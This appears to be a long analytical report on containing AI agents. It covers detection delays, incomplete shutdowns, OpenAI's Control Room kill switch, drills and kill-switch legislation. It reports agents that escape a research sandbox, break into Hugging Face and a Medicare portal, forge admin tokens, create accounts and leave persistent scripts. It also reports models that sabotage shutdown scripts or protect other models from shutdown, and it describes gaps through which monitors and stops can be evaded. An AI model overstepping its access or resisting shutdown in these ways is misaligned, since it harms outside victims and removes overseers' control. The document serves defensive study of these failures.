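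OpenAI's Australian case is one of the few with separate dates for the incident, its discovery and its disclosure to the government. On 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation and opened public files and some private ones. OpenAI found this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

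It took 54 days to detect the access and another 30 to tell the affected party. The agent had tried one route, been denied access and then tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that this sequence should have been a red flag. A monitor could have reacted to it before any harm was done, though the warning might have been short.

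For Anthropic and Google, the public dates show only the total time between incident and public acknowledgment. The earliest of Anthropic's test incidents was in April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. Google's was in May, and the company confirmed it in September.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to public disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face (11 July) | About 8 days | 2 days | 10 days |
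| OpenAI, Medicare portal (18 June) | 54 days | About 6 weeks | About 14 weeks |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot (20 September) | About 15 minutes | Less than a week | Less than a week |
| Anthropic, test incidents (from April) | – | – | 3 to 4 months |
| Google (May) | – | – | 3 to 5 months |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because Anthropic may have noticed its incidents quickly and spent the time investigating them, or it may have noticed them in July. OpenAI's range, from 15 minutes to 54 days, is more informative. Its shortest delay is the most recent, which fits the company's account that its monitoring has improved, but three cases are too few to show a trend.

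More long detection delays will probably emerge. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is still reviewing old records, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. Any case this review finds will already be weeks or months old. Incidents that nobody finds are missing from any list of known delays, so such a list makes monitoring look better than it is.

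Leaving out near-misses distorts the list in the opposite direction. If a monitor catches an agent in two minutes and staff stop it before it reaches anything, the developer may have no incident to disclose, so the fastest responses may never enter the public record.

### Publishing the delays

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing four times for every incident and near-miss: when the agent acted, when the first signal appeared, when a person decided what to do, and when the last agent stopped. They would list the date of disclosure separately. Outsiders could then calculate how long each stage of the response took instead of guessing from press statements.

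OpenAI has shown that a developer can publish a detailed timeline of an incident. Its first announcement about Hugging Face did not say how long the agents had had access before anyone detected them, as The Record pointed out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University asking for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". A month later OpenAI published a timeline to the minute, which the calculations above rely on. It has not published a similar record of the alerts that its staff investigated and dismissed, which would show whether the decision of 27 June was unusual.

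Undetected incidents need a different method, such as planting harmless forbidden actions like the test login suggested earlier. The developer could publish what share of these actions reached a human reviewer and how long each took. An outsider could choose the actions so that nobody could tune the monitor to them in advance. METR has also called for independent investigators to judge whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of an incident. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, and these could include the detection time.

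## Whether shutdown works

Staff can carry out a stop order correctly and still leave much of an incident uncontained. They may end an agent's processes within seconds but miss a program it launched, a password it copied or a second copy of the model on another team's machines. Shutdown has six parts, and each can fail while the others succeed.

Staff stop the job by ending the processes that run the agent, as they did by minute 55 in the invented case. They can also cut off the model's output, so the agent's software has no model to decide what to do next. Revoking a password or access token makes it useless to anyone who holds it. Staff then have to remove what the agent left behind, such as the nightly job on the storage server, and find every copy of the model, including saved weights that someone could start up again. Finally, they may have to undo effects on other people's systems.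 In the invented case, only the supplier could do most of that.

### Why ending the process isn't enough

An agent's work may continue after the agent is stopped, because it may have passed work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or started a program that runs on its own. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds that it may have saved instructions in shared memory, where other agents will read them after the run has ended. Stopping an agent can also trigger a new task. In one of Lu's examples, a program monitors a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops, so staff would have to disable that task before stopping the agent.

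Lu's remedy is a coordinated shutdown. The test environment records everything each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses, and keeps this record where the agents can't reach it. When staff order a stop, a controller works through the record, cancelling tasks, disabling schedules and revoking access. A separate verifier then looks for anything still running, pending or able to log in. If the danger is immediate, the verifier checks after the stop to avoid delaying it.

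A verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, which makes verification easier. It can detect that a program is still running without understanding how the agent broke into the server. But it has to check the right places. If the nightly job is missing from the record, the controller won't cancel it, and a verifier that relies on the same record will miss it too. Lu accepts that verification is only as good as its evidence, and reports no trial of the design.

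A shutdown depends on a complete list of everything the stop command has to reach. A developer with a fast, reliable stop command can still fail to shut a system down if that list is missing something.

### OpenAI's containment work in July 2026

OpenAI's staff were still adding to their inventory ten days after the alert that led them to the Hugging Face attack. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. Early on 20 July, according to OpenAI, they terminated six pods (units in which a cluster of machines runs software) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, on the package server that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

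A list of jobs is an incomplete inventory. Agents had created the six pods directly, so a responder who ended every run that a researcher had started could have left all of them in place. The agents may also have created more than those six. OpenAI's timeline says that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but OpenAI doesn't say who deleted them. If the agents did, staff would need logs to learn what had existed, because a search of the live system would no longer find it.

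The 311 repositories were on a service that OpenAI had set up to supply software. An inventory organised by purpose would have listed it as a source of packages and given nobody a reason to search it for messages. OpenAI says how many repositories its staff disabled, but not how they searched or whether they searched again.

An agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July. The account lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs, even though accounts should be the easiest item to count because the server lists them. Any agent still running that had the login could have used the account in the meantime.

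A complete list of accounts would still not have covered all the agents' access. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen, along with code for forging access tokens, in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used the key to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted. Deleting accounts does not prevent this, because whoever holds the key can make new credentials until staff replace it.

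The episode also shows that retiring the model that caused an incident isn't enough, because a different model can use what earlier agents left behind. Access can also continue after a run ends. On 9 July, agents had obtained tokens for the package server that were valid for a year. These gave only anonymous access, and later attempts to turn them into administrator access failed, but they would have remained usable even with no agent running.

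### Finding every copy of the model

OpenAI writes that by 23 July all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack "were reported shut down", and that it had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the main model and models derived from it. It doesn't explain what was left to stop after 23 July. Staff may not have counted the derived models as part of the family, or the report may have been premature. To compile a complete inventory, staff first had to decide what counted as a copy.

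On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family. It had carried little traffic, which probably explains why staff missed it. A search that starts with the busiest systems may never find a dormant copy. OpenAI doesn't report that this checkpoint did any harm, but its discovery shows that the report of 23 July was wrong and that nobody found the error for six days.

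OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to search after the shutdown was supposedly complete, and for publishing what it found. It also moved the copies it knew of to restricted storage, which makes a later restart less likely but doesn't cover copies that staff haven't found.

Some of OpenAI's other measures did not depend on an accurate inventory. It first blocked all outbound network access from the research environment's agent workloads, later removed the package server from that environment, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding a system removes leftovers that nobody has identified, as long as staff don't copy them back in. It also interrupts work unrelated to the incident. Lu writes more generally that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work.

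None of this could reverse what had happened at Hugging Face. The agents had installed a script on some of its servers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. Shutting down every agent at OpenAI would have left the script in place. Hugging Face had to remove it and revoke its own credentials. Revoking a credential could prevent further copying of private data but could not retrieve any copies the agents had already made. For this reason, Lu puts most weight on keeping agents inside the outer boundary.

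### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a new way of stopping research jobs on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that draws on a model and can cut off the model's output. It works as follows:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Jobs that run agents also need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.
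2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job, and produces output only if it does.
4. To stop the job, a person or an automated monitor sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and engines refuse its later requests.
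5. If Control Room is down and an engine can't get authorisation, the engine refuses the request.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a caching layer that OpenAI needs to handle the volume of requests. A cache stores recent answers so that a system doesn't have to request them again, so an engine can continue to act on an approval issued shortly before the stop order until the stored approval expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

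The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on the agent or the job's own code. OpenAI's research jobs belong to many teams, change often and may contain bugs, whereas relatively few pieces of software run the models. Even an agent with full control of its sandbox can't produce another word if the engine rejects its requests. Control Room would also have allowed a less disruptive shutdown in the invented case. If each of the forty copies had its own identifier, the security lead could have cut off the one that logged in to the storage server and let the other thirty-nine continue while the engineer read the log.

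Refusing requests during an outage also makes a Control Room failure obvious, because research stops and people complain. A broken alarm, by contrast, can go unnoticed for months. However, every fault in the system delays researchers' work, which creates some pressure to weaken the rule. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and that the remaining research jobs were due to follow within days.

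### What Control Room leaves running

Control Room deals directly with only one of the six parts of shutdown. The table applies it to the invented case.

| Part of shutdown | What staff need to do | Does Control Room do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the job | End the agent's processes | No: they may keep running without a model |
| Cut off model output | Refuse the agent's requests | Yes, within 35 seconds, if the engine checks |
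| Revoke credentials | Cancel the password and anything else the agent read | No |
| Remove what the agent left behind | Delete the nightly job | No |
| Find every copy of the model | Search for other runs and saved weights | Partly: it tracks registered jobs |
| Undo outside effects | Help the supplier to clean up | No |

Control Room would probably have helped with the checkpoint of 29 July. Even a copy with little traffic has to request authorisation when somebody uses it, so it would have appeared among the registered jobs. Saved weights that nobody is running make no requests, so they would not appear.

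An ordinary program can keep running without a model. The script on Hugging Face's servers could have polled for commands seven times during the 35-second delay and would have kept polling afterwards, but it would soon have had nothing to do without an agent writing new commands. A program left behind could be more dangerous if it could consult another company's model, which Control Room doesn't govern. It could do so through the kind of connection to an outside chatbot that an OpenAI agent found in September.

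The system also depends on every engine making the check. Someone could set up an engine without it, to save time or by mistake, and an agent with enough access might do the same. OpenAI continuously runs automated searches, some carried out by agents, for engines that bypass Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* also mentions these searches. They are the most relevant testing that OpenAI has described, because they can show when some engines no longer make the check.

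OpenAI has published little evidence that outsiders could use to judge the system. CIOL notes that there is no independent security assessment, no independent measurement of performance under different conditions, and no count of how often staff have used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure. It may well be right, since a developer can set how long a cached approval lasts, but it applies only to engines that make the check.

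Control Room covers research jobs, but not ChatGPT or the models other companies use through OpenAI's services. OpenAI says those run on more centralised infrastructure that already has ways to take a model offline. Automatic stops cover less than Control Room because they need a monitor, and in an unmonitored job a person has to notice the problem first. In August, OpenAI required its misalignment monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the output it covers, which is a reason not to monitor everything.

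### Experiments on models that interfere with shutdown

Control Room keeps the stop mechanism out of the agent's reach, and a well-known 2025 experiment shows why. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models a script with easy maths problems to solve one at a time. In the script, the researchers warned the models that they might get a message saying their machine was about to shut down, and asked them to allow the shutdown. The models could edit the shutdown script.

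Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that in 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. They did this by replacing the shutdown script with instructions to skip the shutdown. The other models tested, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, complied every time.

A clean record over 100 runs doesn't rule out a low rate of interference. A model that interferes in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of completing 100 runs without interfering. At that rate, if 1,200 agents received a stop order, the number that used the main message board in July, about 36 would interfere. The models Palisade tested are also long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

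There is also a dispute about what the experiment measured. The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve all the problems and to allow the shutdown. A model that put the task first may have ranked these instructions wrongly, without any wish to keep running. This is compatible with Palisade's own suggestion that training on maths and coding problems may have rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

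Responders face the same conflict in real incidents, because an agent that staff want to stop nearly always has an unfinished task. Palisade had also told the models explicitly which instruction should take priority. The objection changes little for a response plan, since an agent that deletes the shutdown script out of confusion is still running afterwards. It matters more for the remedy. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding but might do nothing about a model that was trying to stay on.

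Testing is also complicated because an agent should sometimes ignore an order to stop. If any web page could halt an agent by displaying the words "shut down now", attackers would exploit this. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses the problem by letting the agent check a digital signature on the request. The method takes a recorded session, such as one in which an agent was repairing software, inserts a shutdown request partway through and records whether the agent halts. If the agent verifies the request and continues anyway, doubt about the source can't explain its failure to stop. The test is also less artificial than giving an agent a list of sums and a shutdown script, because it starts from realistic tasks.

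Models may also interfere with the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model. This is relevant to Control Room because OpenAI's monitors are AI models that can order a job to stop. A monitor that only labels transcripts has far fewer ways to protect another model than an agent with tools, but it could still fail to raise an alert. A developer could test for this by checking whether a monitor flags the same action less often when a flag would end another model's run.

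Victims have a harder problem because they can't reach the machine running the agent. Hugging Face could remove the July agents from its systems but had no way to stop them at OpenAI. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests whether outsiders can halt an agent through the content it reads. In one scenario, planted instructions stopped an agent based on Grok 4.3 in 88% of runs, but in only 4% when the agent was configured to bypass such measures. For the open model Gemma 4, the figure fell from 50% to zero. Planted text might therefore stop a careless operator's agent, but victims couldn't rely on it against an operator who had prepared for it.

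These experiments show that a developer shouldn't leave the stop mechanism where an agent can change it, or depend on the agent's consent. They don't show that an agent could defeat a stop that an inference engine enforces. OpenAI's account of the events in July describes no agent trying to prevent its own termination, and the company found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. But by then the agents had read credentials for the security monitoring tool, so they may have been able to interfere if they had tried.

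### Who gives the order, and at what cost

A stop mechanism helps only if someone uses it. OpenAI has since explained why its September training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected" and that this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all.

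Staff apparently took the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that no stop was needed. Control Room won't remove this risk and could increase it, because the more often monitors end jobs automatically, the easier it is to assume that a job still running has passed some check. A 35-second switch would also have made little difference in September if staff had taken the same two and a half hours to use it. Letting the monitor trigger the shutdown, or enforcing OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts, would help more.

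The other reason for hesitating is the disruption a shutdown causes. Ending one evaluation wastes some computing time, but other people depend on a shared service or a released model. Lu's design requires a trusted replacement to take over any essential service before staff stop the agent running it, which is sensible but takes preparation. Without a replacement, whoever orders the shutdown has to weigh a possible harm against a certain outage.

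Smaller stops make this easier. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the switch also blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it covers a part of shutdown that Control Room doesn't. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim. Alex Goryachev points out on his website that a company running agents on somebody else's model can shut down only its own use of that model.

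A developer also has to decide when work may start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training of this kind on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. The approval that Control Room requires for agent jobs therefore depends on a standard that OpenAI considers unfinished.

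### Orders from governments

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of powerful AI systems to have a means of shutting them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, who doesn't bear the developer's costs, order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. It has not become law. According to an article on the website of Lieu's office, the Secretary's power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

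The bill deals more with whether companies are willing to shut a model down than with whether shutdown works. An official can order a company to stop a model, but the company still has to find every copy. In July, OpenAI needed six days after the reported shutdown to find the last known checkpoint. CPO Magazine puts the bill's maximum fine at $20 million a day. If an official had ordered a complete shutdown by 23 July, and the law treated the overlooked checkpoint as a violation, OpenAI could have faced up to $120 million in fines for those six days. Fines that large would encourage developers to keep good inventories of their models. They could also discourage developers from reporting another copy when they found one, unless the law reduced the penalty for companies that reported their own mistakes.

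The government would probably also act too late to prevent the first harm. Officials have to learn of an incident before they can order anything, and OpenAI itself took more than a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. An order could still limit later harm, particularly if a developer refused to stop a model it was selling.

Goryachev writes that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. This power could help if a released model proved dangerous. But OpenAI never put the main model behind the July attack on the market, so there would have been nothing to withdraw.

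An older proposal would make shutdown less dependent on inventories. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid licence. This is similar to Control Room's rule of refusing output without authorisation, but applied to hardware. An unlisted copy of a model would stop when the licence for its chips expired. The authorities would need to know which chips to stop, and the proposal would not affect copies running on chips that need no licence.

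### Measuring what a shutdown misses

A developer could estimate how much its searches miss by having outsiders hide harmless items in its systems before a shutdown test. These might include an idle checkpoint, a scheduled job, a spare access token and a program that starts when an agent's signal stops. Staff who don't know what was hidden or where would order the shutdown and then search for whatever remained.

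If the outsiders plant *m* items and staff find *k* of them, along with *n* genuine leftovers from the agents, a rough estimate of the number of genuine leftovers is

**n × m / k**

Suppose staff find 16 of 20 planted items and 24 real leftovers. The estimated total of real leftovers is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30, which suggests about six remain. The method assumes that real leftovers are as easy to find as planted items. Agents may hide things better than the outsiders do, in which case the true number is higher. The developer should also calculate the figure separately for credentials, programs and model copies, because a combined figure could hide a poor search for model copies if the search for credentials was thorough.

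OpenAI could run such a test on Control Room by having outsiders set up an inference engine that skips the authorisation check, then timing how long OpenAI's checks take to find it. To test whether agents interfere with a shutdown, testers could give a current model a long task and access to a decoy copy of the stop mechanism, then send a signed order to halt. They could repeat this thousands of times to detect rare interference. The results would need to include the time from the order to the last activity of any kind, and the number of planted items that staff never found.

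## What exercises can and cannot show

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Ya Libnan's repost of the article, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson doesn't say how often the teams meet, whether any scenario involves an agent that has left its sandbox, or what OpenAI changed afterwards.

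Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Digital Trends describes much of the planning as preparation to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. NDTV reports that one scenario is a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test environment. Something similar happened in July. These exercises start after containment has failed, so they can't show whether it would have held. Anthropic declined to comment.

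Developers have also joined exercises run by governments. On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a half-day tabletop at the Pentagon for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Army's own account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (EIN Presswire), describes the scenario as a future crisis in which an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Army plans to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days. The executives attended as possible suppliers of those tools, not as people whose own agents might escape their control.

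Other government work is further from testing a response plan. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a joint testing exercise that examined models for problems such as leaks of sensitive information. NIST plans to set up a group for people who manage AI incidents, and MeriTalk reports that the group's activities could include tabletop exercises.

None of this shows whether staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft practise stopping their own agents. Sending an executive to the Pentagon is no evidence either way, and neither is Anthropic's earlier promise to hold exercises.

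### What the US agencies recommend

The US government now recommends drills specifically for control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends in a single sentence that developers run drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. Including detection is an improvement on exercises that begin with an alert. But the recommendation sets no frequency or pass mark and doesn't say whether staff should know about drills in advance, so a yearly discussion of those four topics would arguably satisfy it.

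The agencies ask for more with technical controls. They want developers to test and red-team these controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. Using both is useful because a person may think of tricking a colleague, while an AI system can try thousands of routes through a network overnight. The agencies also say developers should use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The July incident supports this warning because it also began as a test of what agents could attack.

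Monitors need testing too. According to National Law Review's summary of the guide, developers should red-team their monitors and treat anything a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor. They should also place canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to access. Canaries may work well at the moment, but stealthier agents would trigger fewer of them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects attackers' agents to run into decoys because the agents currently favour speed over stealth.

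The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a further recommendation, that developers have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Staff could easily test this policy by switching off a monitor on purpose and checking whether the runs it covers stop.

Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and may replay the incident to test the strengthened controls. A replay can confirm that staff have closed a known hole, but finding other holes requires trying new attacks. OpenAI's rebuilt package server would probably have passed a replay, because staff had blocked the route that agents used in June, but agents soon got out through a separate flaw.

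The National Law Review article predicts that the guide, though voluntary, will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also predicts that the guide's definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, in which case insurers may ask developers about drills before any regulator does.

### Starting too late and stopping too early

Suppose OpenAI had held a tabletop exercise in early June 2026, and the facilitator had begun by saying, "An alert has fired. Agents in a hacking evaluation have taken over the package server and are using it to reach the rest of our network." Nearly everyone would have said to stop the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff faced almost exactly this situation and advised that the run could continue.

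The two groups had different jobs. The facilitator begins by telling participants that a monitor has worked, that the alert is genuine and that the agents control the server, a fact the real responders seem to have missed. Participants can also infer that the matter is important because the company has gathered them to discuss it. The staff on call had only evidence of a port sweep by agents whose assigned task was hacking. In the invented case, an opening like this would remove the first 20 of the 55 minutes and make the 30-minute decision much easier. The exercise therefore doesn't test detection, and it tests the decision only after the facilitator has removed the doubt.

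A test can also end too early. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began to review the alert after 18 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours after that. If a drill modelled on the incident had ended when the review began, the organisers would have recorded an excellent result.

The same limit applies to the best evidence OpenAI has offered for its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity from July with the new safeguards in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This gives some basis for OpenAI's earlier claim of a day's notice. However, OpenAI's published timeline puts about 76 hours between the escape and the breach, so the company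 may be dating one of the two events differently. The replay ended with the alert, so nobody had to decide how to respond.

A CISA test shows how much an exercise's results depend on where it starts. According to Compliance Hub's account of a 2026 advisory, CISA's red team secretly broke into two organisations. At the first, nobody noticed, and the testers moved onto the security analysts' computers and read their messages and email to find out whether anyone had seen them. At the second, staff isolated the three compromised machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. CISA then abandoned stealth and restarted the test assuming the attackers were already inside, a method called "assume breach".

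Assume-breach testing is useful because it shows what defenders do once they know about an intruder. But if CISA had used it from the start at the first organisation, the analysts might have done respectably and never learned that they couldn't see an intruder on their own machines. A tabletop exercise that opens with an alert also doesn't test whether defenders would notice an intrusion themselves.

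### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost all access and are no longer doing anything.

Staff shouldn't rely on the agents' replies, because an agent may acknowledge the order while its harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, can still send commands. To check access in the invented case, staff would use a separate machine to try every password and access token the forty agents had held, and confirm that none works. They would also look for activity in the logs of the servers the agents had used, because logs that the agents can edit are weak evidence.

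The agent in the invented case left a job that runs once a night, so checking for activity ten minutes after the order would find nothing. Staff have to search for scheduled jobs directly or keep watching for longer than the longest possible gap between runs of anything the agents set up.

The organisation should test the agents as a team, because stopping only one would not reveal whether another had taken over its unfinished work or could restart the stopped agent. A reasonable drill would give the agents a shared task and order them to stop partway through.

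A stand-down drill doesn't test whether an organisation can find every agent it needs to stop, because the organisation already knows which agents those are. In July, OpenAI was still discovering another checkpoint ten days after the decisive alert. The drill also begins with somebody giving the order to stop, so it can't show whether anyone would give that order in a real incident.

### OpenAI's automated probes

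OpenAI plans to test its research systems much more often than any team of people could. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is adding automated probes of its controls and building tools that use its own models to test the security of its research environments. It intends to move towards continuous red-teaming by agents. The tests will cover individual systems as well as supporting services and how staff have configured them. Testing supporting services is the right lesson to draw from July, because the package server was one.

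In the invented case, a prober might search everything an agent can read for passwords, try each one every hour, and raise an alarm if any works. It would have found the password on the package server even if none of the forty agents had used it.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its strengthened containment. It reported weaknesses involving escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for such weaknesses and for publishing that it found some. Mediafax reports that, after the September breach, OpenAI had also added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough by itself. A tester can check that claim by switching off one block and seeing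 whether the other holds.

A model that probes the barriers can find only weaknesses within its abilities, so barriers that hold against one model may fail against a later one. The probes also don't test how staff respond, and OpenAI's plan of action lists no exercise in which staff would have to use their new escalation triggers and decision rights. The events of 27 June and 20 September suggest that staff need practice at least as much as the barriers need testing.

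### Matching exercises to assumptions

The table shows whether each main type of exercise can test each of the four assumptions set out at the start. "Partly" means the exercise can test the assumption only for the scenario or system used.

| Exercise | Warning comes early enough | Shutdown works | Staff do as well in a real incident | Failures are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop that opens with an alert | No | No | No, though it can reveal unclear authority | Only if a participant already knows of a gap |
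| Unannounced page to on-call staff | No: measures only how fast they answer | No | Partly | Partly: shows whether the page arrives |
| Stand-down drill | No | Partly: for agents whose location staff know | No: the order is part of the plan | Partly, if staff check independent logs |
| Replay of a recorded incident | Partly: for an incident already understood | No | No | Partly: for the same actions |
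| Automated probes and red-teaming | Partly, if the monitor is running | No, unless a probe triggers a stop | No | Partly: for the barriers and monitors attacked |
| Announced full-scale exercise | Partly, but staff are watching for it | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unannounced full-scale exercise | Partly | Partly | Partly, and better than any other type | Partly |

No entry is a plain "yes", because every exercise involves particular agents on particular systems. Expensive exercises also don't replace cheaper ones, because an annual full-scale exercise tests one route out of the sandbox, while a prober can test hundreds each night.

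### What a run of passes proves

Developers may point to a series of successful drills. Suppose that a plan fails with probability *p* each time and that the drills are independent. The chance of passing *n* drills in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that the results can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

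| Drills held, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 drills without a failure, the plan might still fail about one time in seven. The true rate may be far lower, but the drills haven't shown that. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 drills, which would take about 300 years at one drill a year, the frequency OpenAI once proposed.

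A developer could test automated functions 300 times in a day by starting and stopping 300 batches of agents. But it can't wake the same engineer 300 times and expect her to behave as she would in a real incident. Exercises can therefore provide quite strong evidence about how automated functions perform, but much less about how people would respond.

Developers also replace their models, which limits how many drills they can run on each one. If a company holds a drill every week and introduces a new model every three months, it gets about 13 drills per model. Passing all 13 is still consistent with a failure rate of 21%. Some results carry over to the next model, such as those about the on-call rota, which doesn't change with the model, but results about what the agents can reach may not.

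Testing each function separately can also make a plan look more reliable than it is. If detection, assessment, decision and stopping each work 95% of the time, independently, all four work together only about 81% of the time (0.95^4). That figure doesn't include failures when one person hands the incident to another, which separate drills never test.

The arithmetic so far assumes that the drills are a fair sample of real incidents, and they rarely are. Twenty drills in which an agent finds a password on a weekday afternoon are close to one drill repeated twenty times. Say that the drills represent only a share *c* of the incidents a developer will face. In the worst case, the plan fails on all the others, and then

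**highest failure rate = (1 − c) + c × p**

With 20 passed drills that represent a quarter of real incidents, the result is about 78%. If the drills represented four fifths of real incidents, it would fall to 31%. Running more of the original drills would help much less, since even 300 passes would leave it at about 75%.

Nobody knows the true value of *c*, because incidents take forms that scenario writers don't think of. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that, by Anthropic's account, this went undetected for 72 days. A developer that had drilled only for break-ins would have had little practice at noticing such a message or deciding whom to call.

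Failed drills are more informative than successful ones because a single failure proves that the plan can fail and usually shows where. A developer that wants to learn from its exercises should design them to produce failures, and be a little suspicious of a programme that never produces any.

### Designing an exercise that the plan could fail

Before the exercise, organisers should write down what would count as failure and give the list to somebody outside the response team. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that a slow response was good enough. For the invented case, the plan could be counted as failing if any of these happens: an agent, or anything an agent started, is still active 40 minutes after the forbidden login; no member of staff has noticed the login within a day; or the clean-up misses a job or a password that the organisers planted.

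Staff should get no notice, except for two or three people who watch the exercise and can call it off if it goes wrong. None of them should be people whose decisions it tests. At two in the morning on an ordinary night, a stand-in for the agent logs in to a decoy storage server. Forty minutes later, it logs in to a second decoy, which represents the supplier. The stand-in can be a simple script. A real model would be more realistic but also riskier, and it might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

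From then on the organisers say nothing. The response begins only when the company's own systems or staff detect the login, but the organisers time everything from the login itself. If no alert comes by the end of the day, they record a failure. They don't ring the engineer to help the exercise along, because the rest of the exercise would then test a different and easier plan.

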